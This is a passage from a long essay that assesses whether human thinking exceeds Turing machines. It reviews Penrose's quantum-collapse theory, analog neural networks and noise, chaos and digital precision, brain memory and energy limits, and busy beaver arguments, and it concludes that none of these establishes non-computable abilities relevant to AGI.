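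They often assume the collapse happens about every 25 milliseconds, to match a known rhythm of brain activity. That requires an *E* of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. If we treat a tubulin as about 9,000 carbon nuclei, each displaced by its own width, the superposition must include roughly 40 billion tubulins.

Nothing so far goes beyond a Turing machine. If each collapse picks a result at random, with the usual quantum probabilities, it doesn't exceed a Turing machine any more than a coin toss does, provided the probabilities are computable. Penrose acknowledges this, and says that the non-computability would enter through *which* of the superposed states nature selects, and probably not through the timing. Other physicists' models of gravitational collapse are very similar to his but entirely random. He describes his reasons for expecting non-computability as "admittedly far from conclusive".

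A non-computable pattern of collapses would help a mathematician only if it were connected with mathematical truth, for example by making people more likely to accept true statements about which programs stop. The theory does not explain how there could be such a connection. The pattern would also have to be compatible with all the laboratory experiments in which quantum results look random.

Penrose notes that his argument applies equally to machines with an oracle for the halting problem, to machines with an oracle for the halting problem of *those* machines, and so on up a very long series. The missing physics must therefore exceed all of them. He takes this as a sign of how mysterious understanding is, but it could equally be a sign that the argument proves too much, as we would expect if Chalmers's diagnosis is right.

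### Whether a microtubule could stay in superposition

Contact with the surroundings destroys a superposition, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how long this would take in a brain. He estimated around 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing, in which about a million sodium ions are in two places at once, and around 10⁻¹³ seconds for an excitation travelling along a microtubule. Thinking takes place over thousandths of a second or longer, so on these figures such superpositions would not last long enough to play a part in it.

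Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed the wrong superposition. He had assumed that charges were separated by about the width of a microtubule, whereas in their theory atomic nuclei are separated by about the width of a nucleus. With this and other corrections, Tegmark's formula gave 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, still hundreds of times too short for a 25-millisecond collapse. To make up the difference, they argued that layers of ions, and water ordered by a surrounding gel, could shield the microtubules and extend the time about a thousandfold. Their correction to the superposition is fair, but nobody has shown that this shielding works in a living neuron.

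Penrose had admitted in 1996 that there was no direct evidence of the required quantum states in microtubules, and that it would be "an extraordinary challenge" to see how these states could extend across many neurons. One objection was that colchicine, a gout drug, breaks up microtubules without making patients unconscious. Penrose answered that little of the drug reaches the brain and that most microtubules in neurons resist it. Animals given the drug directly in the brain stay conscious but develop a kind of dementia.

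The dispute about decoherence is only about quantum effects in cells. Even if Hagan and his colleagues were right and microtubules were quantum computers, their output would still be computable.

### Tests of collapse and experiments on microtubules

Physicists have tested the collapse itself using Lajos Diósi's similar model, in which collapse constantly jostles particles and makes charged ones give off faint radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation with a germanium detector at Gran Sasso in Italy, under about 1,400 metres of rock that blocks most cosmic rays. In 2020, they reported too little radiation for the simplest version of the model. To fit the data, the mass of each nucleus would have to be smeared over at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about ten times more than that version predicts.

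Several of the same physicists applied this limit to orchestrated objective reduction in 2022 and judged the theory highly implausible if it uses the simplest version of collapse. By a rough calculation, smearing a nucleus over that distance while displacing it by only its own width reduces *E* by a factor of about 10¹³. A collapse every 25 milliseconds would then need some 10²³ tubulins, thousands of times as many as a brain is likely to contain. Penrose can avoid this conclusion by denying that collapse produces radiation, since he proposed a lifetime for superpositions but not a full account of how they collapse. Either way, the model tested was random, so even a positive result would have confirmed a kind of collapse that a Turing machine with random digits can simulate.

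Recent work on microtubules has looked for quantum effects and for a role in anaesthesia. In 2024 Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues shone ultraviolet light on tubulin, which contains the fluorescent amino acid tryptophan. Separate tubulins re-emitted about 11 per cent of the light they absorbed, and tubulins assembled into microtubules re-emitted about 18 per cent. The researchers attribute the increase to superradiance, in which many molecules share an excitation and emit light together. This is a quantum effect at room temperature, but it lasts nanoseconds at most, and the orchestrated theory needs effects that last milliseconds. In 1996 Penrose considered an earlier proposal for superradiance in microtubules, involving ordered water. He wrote that it was a quantum effect but, as it stood, not the kind of coherence his argument requires.

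In another experiment from 2024, Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues injected male rats with either epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, or an inactive liquid, then anaesthetised them with 4 per cent isoflurane. The rats given epothilone B took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex that turns them upright, a difference of 1.9 standard deviations. This is some evidence that isoflurane acts partly through microtubules. But it could do so by interfering with their ordinary mechanical or transport work, so the result doesn't show that a quantum state is involved, let alone a non-computable one.

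No measurement on a cell seems able to show non-computability directly, and Penrose agrees that there is no direct experimental test for it. He compares it to determinism, which nobody observes directly. Physicists test a theory in other ways and, if it survives, accept what its mathematics implies. On this view, the evidence for non-computable collapse would be a well-tested theory whose equations describe a process no Turing machine could simulate. In 1996 Penrose wrote that this theory had "yet to be discovered", and it still has not been found.

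## 1991 to 2026: noise, finite memory and energy as limits on brains and computers

A brain could exceed Turing machines without new physics if the voltages in its neurons and the strengths of the connections between them were precise enough. Scientists usually describe these quantities with real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. A Turing machine can print the digits of only some real numbers. In the early 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag worked out what a network of simple artificial neurons could compute if every digit could affect the result.

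### Where the extra power of real numbers comes from

Each neuron in their networks has an activation between 0 and 1. At every step it multiplies the activations of the other neurons by fixed numbers called weights and adds up the results, together with any input. The sum becomes its new activation, except that anything below 0 counts as 0 and anything above 1 counts as 1. The number of neurons never changes. What the network can compute depends on which numbers may serve as weights, as Šíma (2021), in *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages*, explains:

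| Weights | What the networks can compute |
|---|---|
| Whole numbers | Whatever a finite automaton can, which is a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape |
| Fractions | Whatever a Turing machine can |
| Any real numbers | The answers to every yes-or-no problem about strings of symbols, including non-computable ones |

With whole-number weights, every activation is 0 or 1, so a network of *N* neurons has at most 2^*N* states. It can't check, for strings of every length, whether a row of zeros is followed by equally many ones, because it has too few states to count the zeros in a long enough row.

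With fractions, a single activation can act as an unlimited memory. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.131, representing the string 1, 3, 1. To put a 3 in front, the network divides by ten and adds 0.3, giving 0.3131. To remove it, the network multiplies by ten and subtracts 3. Two such numbers can hold a Turing machine's whole tape, one for each side of the square it is scanning. Siegelmann and Sontag built a universal Turing machine from fewer than 100,000 of these neurons in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991). They reduced the number to about 1,000 in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1992).

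Real weights let a network use numbers that no Turing machine can compute. One such number, *w*, has 3 as its *n*-th digit if program *n* ever stops and 1 if it doesn't. A network with *w* as a weight can determine whether program *n* stops by shifting the digits of *w* to the left until the *n*-th comes first, then reading it.

In *Analog Computation Via Neural Networks*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1993) used a more efficient version of this trick. One of the network's weights stores a series of circuits, one for each input length, and the network finds the right circuit and runs it. Such a series exists for every yes-or-no problem, computable or not, because there are finitely many inputs of each length and a circuit can list the answers. Only this weight needs to be irrational, and the others can be fractions. For most problems, the number of steps grows exponentially with the length of the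 input.

So the network reads the answer from a weight that already contains it, rather than working out which programs stop. To set the first thousand digits of *w*, someone would already need to know which of the first thousand programs stop. Preparing Pour-El and Richards's wave had the same problem.

Siegelmann and Sontag replied that their weights represent physical constants such as resistances, which affect a system's behavior whether or not anyone can measure or compute them. That is fair, and such constants may well be non-computable. But, as with the biased coin of the 1956 random machines, nothing in the model explains why their digits would encode anything worth knowing. Siegelmann uses such a coin in the variant described in *Super-Turing Computation*, where it adds computational power to a network with fractional weights, although no neuron reads the bias.

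Another variant needs no infinite precision. Cabessa and Strozecki (2023), in *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe networks whose weights change over time. Even if each weight is always 0 or 1, these networks can be as powerful as those with real weights. This looks a little like Gödel's picture of a mind that keeps developing. But the extra power comes from the sequence of changes, which must itself be non-computable, so anyone applying the model to people would have to say what in a person's development supplies such a sequence.

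Siegelmann and Sontag also proved that in a run of *T* steps, only a number of digits proportional to *T* can affect the result. If we cut the weights off after that many digits, they become fractions and the network still gives the same answers. So for any run as long as a human life, some network with fractional weights would give the same answers, though we might not know which fractions to choose.

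### What noise does to the digits

To answer correctly about program 1,000, the network needs *w* to be accurate to about one part in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Nothing in a brain is nearly that steady. One neuron's effect on another varies by chance from one signal to the next, because it depends on how many molecules the first releases and how many of them bind to the second.

Siegelmann and Sontag noted that, for any given running time, their networks can tolerate errors below a certain size. But that limit shrinks as the running time grows, and the noise in a real device doesn't shrink with it.

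Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, considered any system with a fixed number of continuous quantities that stay within fixed bounds. At each step the system follows its rule, and then noise moves it at random to a nearby state, or sometimes to a distant one. They required only that it give the right answer with a probability above one half by some fixed margin. They proved that, under a mild condition on the noise, such a system can do no more than a finite automaton, however small the noise, however long it runs and whatever real numbers it has as weights.

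This is because noise blurs the system's record of the past. After a given input, the system might be in any of many states, each with some probability. If two inputs lead to nearly the same spread of probabilities, the system's later answers will be nearly the same too, so it can't reliably answer yes to one and no to the other. In a bounded space, the blurred spreads fall into finitely many groups of nearly identical members, and these groups behave like the states of a finite automaton.

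Maass and Orponen's result also covers networks of neurons that communicate by spikes, as most neurons in the brain do. They also proved a converse, that for any task a finite automaton can do, there is a network that does it perfectly as long as the noise stays below a certain size.

According to Cabessa and Strozecki, neural networks with real-valued weights can still compute more than Turing machines if their randomness consists of discrete events like coin tosses, which don't change the weights' digits. Noise that shifts the continuous values themselves, which is plentiful in brains, removes this extra power and can even make a network weaker than finite automata in general.

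Piccinini objected that Turing's reason for counting only finitely many states of mind applied to calculation but not to catching a ball. Noise provides a reason that applies to both. A brain may pass through a continuous infinity of states, but if Maass and Orponen's model fits it, it can reliably use only finitely many. The model simplifies the brain by assuming that it changes in separate steps and has a fixed number of parts. A person with an endless supply of paper doesn't fit the model, because each new sheet adds more states.

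### Memory as what one moment passes on to the next

Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2019), in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*, found a way to measure the memory of any physical system, whether or not it has anything that looks like a memory chip. They define it as the most information the system can carry from one moment to the next:

*M* = the largest possible value of *I*(*X*ₜ; *X*ₜ₊₁).

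Here *X*ₜ is the system's state at time *t*, and *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one state reduces uncertainty about the other. We take the maximum over all possible distributions of the present state.

A system with *N* possible states can store at most log₂ *N* bits. A single quantity between 0 and 1 with noise of size *ε* has roughly 1/*ε* values that we can tell apart a moment later, so it can store about log₂(1/*ε*) bits. Noise of one part in a thousand leaves about 10 bits, and reducing the noise a thousandfold, to one part in a million, adds only about 10 more.

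Braverman and colleagues propose that this memory limits what any physical system can compute, even in unlimited time. Their space-bounded Church–Turing thesis says that a system with *s* bits of memory can solve only problems that a Turing machine could solve with memory no greater than some fixed power of *s*. Quantum computers probably don't break this rule, because an ordinary computer can simulate one with about the square of its memory, though it may take far longer.

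The thesis is a conjecture, but Braverman and colleagues prove an important part of it. Mathematicians have constructed quite simple systems that follow computable rules but have non-computable long-run statistics. No Turing machine can calculate, to whatever accuracy is required, what share of its time such a system will spend in each region. Braverman and colleagues show that adding any small amount of random noise makes these statistics computable, provided that the system is compact. Roughly, a system is compact if, for any accuracy we choose, finitely many sample points come that close to every possible state.

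In outline, the noise keeps the system's possible long-run patterns well apart, so there can be only finitely many of them, and an exhaustive search finds them all. For a single noisy quantity, a computer could divide the range into cells much narrower than the noise, calculate the chance of moving from each cell to every other, and apply these chances repeatedly until the probability of being in each cell settles. Narrower cells give a more accurate answer.

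The theorem doesn't cover everything that might go on in a brain, because it is about closed systems and a brain constantly receives new input. It also seems to need a computable rule and computable noise, since a coin with a non-computable bias is a noisy system whose long-run statistics reveal the bias. Braverman and colleagues allow that a system's noise might itself be hard to simulate, but they still expect the system to be useless for solving any other hard problem. They also mention a system that can imitate a Turing machine despite noise, but it does so by spreading over an unbounded space, which gives it infinite memory that no brain has.

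### Whether chaos puts a brain beyond digital simulation

In *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully* (September 2026), the science writer Roger Highfield argues that people are too quick to assume a digital computer can do whatever a brain does. He points out that brains work with continuous quantities and are full of chaotic processes, in which tiny differences grow into large ones. He recalls that Edward Lorenz reran part of a weather simulation in 1961 using rounded numbers from a printout and got completely different weather.

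Using continuous quantities isn't enough to make a machine's results impossible for a digital computer to produce. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (Bournez and Pouly, 2018) describes the analogue machines that engineers used to solve differential equations from 1931. By the 1960s engineers were replacing them with digital ones. The more serious part of Highfield's argument is chaos, for which he relies on an experiment by his co-author Peter Coveney and two colleagues.

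Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019), in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, studied a simple chaotic rule that multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by a constant, keeps only the part after the decimal point, and repeats. If the constant is 2, each step moves the binary digits one place to the left and drops the first. A computer that starts from 0.1011 in binary gets 0.011, then 0.11, then 0.1, then 0, and stays there. For almost every real starting number, the true sequence wanders over the whole range and averages one half, but the computer's long-run average is zero.

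Using more digits only delays this, because a computer stores every number with finitely many digits. With other constants the errors are harder to spot. Boghosian and colleagues calculated what an endless simulation with 32-bit numbers would give, averaged over all possible starting points. Some results were wrong by up to 14 per cent when the constant was 4/3. When it was 3/2, every simulation ended in one of only ten repeating cycles, the longest of which had 11,050 steps. Coveney told Tufts Now (2019) that chaotic systems behave in ways "richer than any digital computer can capture".

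But Boghosian and colleagues could measure these errors only because they had calculated the right answers by computer, using an exact formula. The formula is an infinite sum whose later terms shrink so fast that a program can add up as many as it needs. The averages that the simulation got wrong are therefore computable. The errors arise when a computer keeps the same number of digits however long it runs. A Turing machine can use more digits for a longer run. To follow the doubling rule for a thousand steps and end with ten correct binary digits, it needs the first 1,010 binary digits of the starting number.

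Later work by Klöwer, Coveney and colleagues (2023), *Periodic orbits in chaotic systems simulated at low precision*, makes the practical problem look smaller too. They found that 64-bit numbers reproduced the statistics of the same rule much more accurately, apart from special cases such as doubling. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, the time before a simulation starts to repeat itself grew exponentially with the number of variables. They expect that no present-day computer will ever reach that point when running a climate model with a million variables. They leave open how far even a high-precision simulation strays from the exact mathematics.

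Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the Statistical Reliability of Chaotic Simulations at Reduced Precision*, explain how the errors build up. Rounding sometimes makes two separate paths land on the same number, after which they stay together, so the simulation uses fewer and fewer of the available numbers. In one standard example, 32-bit arithmetic started with more than a billion possible numbers and was using fewer than a million after 100 steps. The best average came from runs of only 95 steps and was about two hundred times more accurate than the average over an endless run. Ah-Weng and Coveney therefore see a case for many short simulations over one long one.

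Rounding up or down at random also often helped. In one example it made the final error about 165 times smaller at 24 binary digits of precision, but more than doubled it at 11 digits.

A digital computer can't reproduce a particular brain's exact sequence of states for long, but neither could that brain. If we returned it to an earlier state, random movements of molecules would soon lead it through different states. No human ability can therefore depend on repeating an exact sequence, so AGI doesn't require it.

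A person who can multiply 12 by 12 on Monday can still do it on Friday, although their brain will have changed in the meantime by much more than a rounding error. This ability must survive such changes, so it can't depend on digits far below the noise. Chaos may amplify tiny random events in the brain into new ideas or unpredictable choices. To match this, a machine would need some random digits, which are easy to supply.

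Highfield argues mainly against the claim that computers could be conscious, and his argument depends on whether consciousness requires a faithful copy of a living brain's dynamics. AGI is a matter of performance, which researchers can test directly. If rounding errors impaired that performance, researchers would see it in the results.

### Finite memory on both sides

A real computer is also a finite automaton. Its memory is limited, and it tolerates noise by treating one wide band of voltages as 0 and another as 1. A deterministic machine with *S* bits of memory has at most 2^*S* states, so it either stops within 2^*S* steps or returns to an earlier state and loops forever. A second machine with about twice as much memory can therefore run the first and count its steps to determine whether it will ever stop.

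This doesn't solve the halting problem, which covers programs that use any amount of memory. Neither a laptop nor a brain can solve it, since neither can hold a program longer than its own memory. Both are finite and therefore weaker than a Turing machine, so comparing them means comparing their size, speed and organisation. Penrose could accept this, because his argument is about a mathematician with no limits of time or memory.

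Physics gives an upper limit to the size of a brain's memory. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued that a sphere of radius *R* containing total energy *E* can hold at most

2π*RE* / (ħ*c* ln 2) bits,

where *c* is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. A brain has a mass of about 1.5 kilograms and would fit into a sphere with a radius of 6.7 centimetres. If we count its mass as energy, the limit comes to about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. This is vastly more than neurons could use. If a brain has 10¹⁴ connections and each stores 5 bits, they hold 5 × 10¹⁴ bits between them, or about 60 terabytes. But even the larger figure is finite, and that is the physical assumption we needed earlier to say that a finite table could list all of a person's possible responses.

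### How big a table of responses would be

In 2024 the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human thought and action proceed at about 10 bits per second. A very fast typist produces information at about this rate, hitting about ten keys a second, because English carries about one bit per letter when most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. Eighty years at this rate, without sleep, comes to 2.5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about 3 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

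A table of what a person *would* do is another matter, because it needs a separate row for every course that events might take. The senses deliver far more than 10 bits per second, but suppose that only 10 of them make any difference to what the person does. The table then grows like this:

| Time covered | Bits of input | Rows in the table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 | 1,024 |
| 10 seconds | 100 | about 10³⁰ |
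| 30 seconds | 300 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | about 10 to the power 10,800 |
| 80 years | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | about 10 to the power 7.6 billion |

After half a minute the table has more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could ever build it. It is computable only in the sense that every finite table is. Arguing that human abilities are computable because human lives are finite proves only that this table exists as a mathematical object, which doesn't help anyone build AGI.

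The human brain is only 1.5 kilograms of tissue, so there must be a compact physical mechanism for whatever people can do. We don't yet know whether a digital computer can do the same work at a manageable size and speed.

### Energy and the speed a computer would need

A brain runs on about 20 watts, and this limits how much it can compute. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree. At body temperature, 310 degrees above absolute zero, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain using 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

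Joseph Carlsmith used this limit in a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, which wanted estimates of when advanced AI might arrive. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, starts by granting that a powerful enough computer can perform any cognitive task a brain can. His figures are therefore no evidence for that premise. They estimate how fast the computer would have to be if the premise is true, measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). He spoke to more than thirty experts and considered four methods:

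| Method | Starting point | Carlsmith's view of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | The brain's known mechanisms, modelled in enough detail to do the same tasks | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is plausibly enough |
| Functional | Artificial systems that imitate the retina or the visual cortex, scaled up to the whole brain | Weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low |
| Limit | The brain's energy supply and Landauer's principle | The brain is unlikely to need more than this allows |
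| Communication | How much information moves around inside the brain | Possibly useful, but he had not checked the estimates |

Overall he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, given the right software. He saw a less than 10 per cent chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

The mechanistic range is the product of three quantities. Suppose a brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, each connection carries 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to imitate the effect of one signal. The lowest values give 10¹³ FLOP/s and the highest give 10¹⁷.

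The last of these assumptions is the weakest, because nobody knows how much of the detail inside a neuron matters for thinking. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron, and needed five to eight layers to do it accurately to the millisecond. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons required a network with ten million connections, run a thousand times a second, the total would be about 10²¹ multiplications per second, close to the level Carlsmith thought unlikely. But a computer may be able to do what a brain does without copying each neuron so closely, just as a calculator can do sums without copying the neurons of a person doing them.

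The energy limit also depends on two assumptions that might be false. It gives a speed for the computer only if the brain erases at least one bit for each useful operation and one floating-point operation is enough to imitate that operation. But a physical process can in principle compute without erasing anything, and imitating one molecular event might take many floating-point operations. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method airtight, though some of the experts he consulted were quite confident in arguments of this kind.

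Carlsmith also acknowledges that he is a philosopher by training, that neuroscientists have reached no consensus on the question, and that he suspects the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards lower figures. Besides speed, a computer needs enough memory and a way to move data quickly, and these are often harder to achieve in practice. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its connections. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so the program recomputed the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

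In 2020 a V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000, could do about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10¹⁷. NVIDIA's B200, an AI processor used in data centres in 2026, does about 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. A single B200 is faster than Carlsmith's middle figure, but it draws about 1,000 watts, as much as fifty brains. Reaching 10²¹ FLOP/s would take roughly 450,000 B200s, and the processors alone would draw some 450 megawatts. That is less than the server farms Highfield describes, which draw gigawatts.

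The fastest machines for AI are becoming less suitable for simulating physics. Ah-Weng and Coveney report that when NVIDIA moved from the B200 to the B300, its systems became 50 per cent faster with 4-bit numbers and about 97 per cent slower with 64-bit ones. This would make it harder to copy a brain's chaotic dynamics in detail, but it matters much less for a system that learns its own way of doing the brain's tasks.

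Comparing a brain's power consumption with a large data centre's can easily mislead, because the data centre serves very many people at once and also trains new systems. Training takes much more computation than running the finished system. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith cites needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A computer fast enough to run a program with human abilities may therefore be far too slow to find that program by training.

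## 2000 to 2025: other human abilities claimed to be non-computable

Some arguments that humans have a non-computable ability don't rely on new physics or infinitely precise neurons. Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and cognitive scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, has made several. His most concrete one concerns the busy beaver function, a non-computable function on which people have made progress. He and seven colleagues published this argument in *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem* (2006).

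### The busy beaver argument

The busy beaver function, which Ord used in his argument about the flashing lamp, gives the largest number of steps taken by any *n*-state Turing machine that eventually stops. People know only its first five values, and the fifth is 47,176,870. Bringsjord and his colleagues used Radó's original version, which counts the 1s a machine leaves on its tape rather than the steps it takes, but the argument is the same for both.

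The busy beaver function isn't computable, because it eventually exceeds every computable function. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, we can build a Turing machine that writes a number *n* on its tape, calculates *f*(*n*), and then runs for that many more steps before stopping. Writing *n* takes about as many states as *n* has binary digits, and the rest of the machine stays the same size whatever *n* is. Once *n* is large enough, the whole machine has fewer than *n* states but runs for more than *f*(*n*) steps, so the busy beaver function exceeds *f* from then on.

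Hertel (2020), in *Hypercomputing Minds*, states the argument's key premise: if the human mind can compute the value for *n*, it can eventually compute the value for *n* + 1. People have the value for 1, so they could reach every value by repeating this step. No Turing machine can do that, so on this argument minds are not Turing machines. Bringsjord and colleagues meant the argument to be "formidable, not conclusive", and thought it made Gödel's picture of an endlessly developing mind more precise.

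The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that people can always take one more step. A machine that outputs only correct busy beaver values, and outputs nothing when it can't determine one, can output only finitely many. If it output infinitely many, we could use them to solve the halting problem, just as we could use the flashes of the lamp. So if people are computable and never make a mistake about these values, they will find only finitely many. The premise amounts to denying this, so it is almost the same claim as the conclusion. Five values give it little support, because a machine can find five values too.

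### How people found the fifth value

A five-state machine has ten entries in its table, one for each combination of a state and a scanned symbol. Each entry can take 24 forms, so there are 24¹⁰, or about 63 trillion, possible tables. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps and then stops. To show that this is the record, someone had to prove that every five-state machine still running after that many steps runs forever.

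Owen Kellett, one of Bringsjord's co-authors, thought people would go beyond Turing machines on the Busy Beaver problem. In *A Multi-Faceted Attack on the Busy Beaver Problem* (2005), he argued that human visual reasoning has powers "beyond the Turing limit". His programs could not determine whether 98 five-state machines would ever stop. He drew pictures of how their tapes changed, sorted most of the machines by shape, with names like "leaning Christmas tree" and "counter", and judged by eye that those machines would never stop.

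But his programs already detected simpler Christmas trees and counters automatically. Once someone can say what a pattern is and why it must continue, a computer can look for it. Hertel did something similar on a larger scale, starting with 1,676,482 machines that well-known methods had left undecided. His program searched their tapes for regularities and tried to prove by induction that these continue forever. It settled 1,468,620 of the machines, or 88 per cent. Hertel described this as a bit more evidence for hypercomputing minds, although an ordinary computer had found the proofs.

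The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration that Tristan Stérin started in 2022, completed the proof in July 2024. A contributor who goes by mxdys put it into Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The Coq proof establishes whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops, which is enough to cover all the others. A few general methods handle almost all of them, and contributors wrote individual proofs for about a dozen. Inventing the methods took ingenuity, but a Turing machine that worked through all possible Coq proofs in order would eventually reach this one, so finding the fifth value did not require a non-computable ability.

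The sixth value is far too large to write out. Ord cites a 2022 proof by Shawn Ligocki that it exceeds a tower of fifteen 10s, meaning 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10 and so on. In June 2025 mxdys raised the lower bound to a tower of 2s whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 2s. Finding the exact value also requires determining whether machines such as Antihydra ever stop. Antihydra in effect starts from 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 1.5, rounding down. It stops if it has ever produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so it almost certainly never stops, but as of 2025 nobody had been able to prove it.

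Even a complete solution of the six-state Busy Beaver problem would not show that humans have a non-computable ability. Aaronson explains in *The Zombie Misconception of Theoretical Computer Science* that some program prints the sixth value, whatever it is. Only the function as a whole is non-computable, so only an ability to find all its values would count.

Present methods have a known limit. In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described a machine with about 8,000 states that never stops, assuming that a theory slightly stronger than standard set theory is consistent. Standard set theory cannot prove that the machine never stops. If it could prove the busy beaver value for that many states, it could also prove that the machine was still running after the number of steps given by that value, and so would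 run forever. It therefore cannot prove that value either. By 2024, others had reduced the number of states to 745.

To go beyond this point, people would need new axioms and good reasons to believe them, and to keep going they would need more of both, without end. This is the same task as climbing Turing's ladder of formal systems, and nothing in the history of the first five values suggests that people could do it forever.

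### Reasoning about infinite things

In *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, Bringsjord (2009) offered a different kind of evidence, that people conceive of and reason about functions no Turing machine can compute. He called this a "brute fact", because otherwise there would be no mathematics of hypercomputation. He added that people do this with formal schemes that "cannot even be directly represented" in the languages to which Turing machines are restricted.

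Reasoning about a non-computable function doesn't require computing it. For example, the proof that no machine solves the halting problem takes only a few sentences, and each step follows from earlier ones by ordinary rules. In 2019 Mario Carneiro published a version in Lean, a proof checker, and any laptop can verify it. Mathematicians also use finite descriptions and finite proofs to reason about infinite sets and the infinitely long sentences that some logics allow.

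Bringsjord might reply that the symbols don't capture everything mathematicians mean. For example, the axioms of Peano arithmetic don't rule out infinitely large "numbers", but mathematicians seem to have only the ordinary ones in mind. This may be a real puzzle about meaning, but to use it against the premise that human abilities are computable, someone would have to show that grasping the intended numbers lets people get answers that no program could. The proofs people publish about infinity don't show this, because a machine could print them.

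Bringsjord also relied on René Descartes's prediction that no machine would ever use speech as people do or act sensibly in all the situations of life. In 2009, Bringsjord wrote that the prediction still held. Even then, it was weak evidence for hypercomputation, because machines would also have fallen short if human abilities were computable but nobody had yet found the right programs.

Bringsjord had earlier published *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds* (2004) with Konstantine Arkoudas. They argue that we can imagine a person who speeds up like an accelerating Turing machine, so it is logically possible, even if not physically possible, for a person to solve the halting problem. Since it is logically impossible for a Turing machine to solve it, they conclude that people are not Turing machines.

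But we can imagine a laptop speeding up in the same way, so by this reasoning laptops aren't Turing machines either. In a strict sense they aren't, since a laptop is a physical object and a Turing machine is a mathematical one, but this doesn't give laptops any extra abilities. Likewise, we can't infer from the argument what people can do at the speeds their brains allow.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, took the opposite side to Bringsjord in a proposed debate book. In *Will AI Succeed?* (2022), he argued that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove some aspect of cognition non-computable, and that no such argument is as generally accepted as the halting theorem. This is a fair description of the literature, but it doesn't show that cognition is computable.

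### Savelyev's isolated subject

In *Non-computability of Human Intelligence* (2018), the mathematician Yasha Savelyev tried to repair the arguments of Lucas and Penrose without using Gödel's theorem. The paper begins with a conversation that shows why a simple version of the argument fails. An experimenter gives a person a machine's program and says that the machine prints exactly what the person prints. This claim covers only what the person prints, so a contradiction arises only if they print the machine's Gödel sentence. But like Lucas, they don't know that they match the machine, so they aren't justified in printing it.

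A possible fix is to ask the person only what would follow if the machine matched them. This makes the argument similar to Penrose's second one, and it raises the problem of how to express "this machine matches me" inside a formal system. Savelyev avoids formal systems. His subject is in a controlled environment and receives no outside information except the questions, and each answer depends only on the question and when it is asked. The subject's answers therefore define a mathematical function, which one can compare directly with a Turing machine. Savelyev then constructs a weaker analogue of a Gödel sentence, stated purely in terms of machines.

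Savelyev's theorem is that a certain human subject, as part of a simple physical system, "cannot be both Turing computable and sound in a specific sense". He considers this soundness condition much weaker than Penrose's, because it covers only a limited function associated with the subject and not everything the subject believes. The condition must still hold exactly, and someone who accepts the theorem can reject soundness instead of computability. People are known to make mistakes, while nobody has found a non-computable process in a brain. Savelyev concludes that some physical processes must be non-computable, but this follows only for readers who are more confident of the subject's soundness than of the physical Church–Turing thesis.

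The theorem would also leave a lot of room for AGI. Savelyev says it "may well be true" that, for any given examiner and any limited length of time, someone could build a machine that the examiner would mistake for a person. He adds that nothing in his paper contradicts this.

### Language, movement and interaction

Other authors have claimed that ordinary abilities are beyond Turing machines. In *Infinite Time Turing Machines and their Applications*, Weerawarana and Braun (2025) treat language and motor control as hypercomputation. They use a model of a machine that continues after infinitely many steps. At that point, each square of the tape shows 1 if it held 1 at infinitely many steps, and otherwise 0 or blank, and the machine carries on from there. Such a machine can solve the halting problem in the same way as an accelerating Turing machine.

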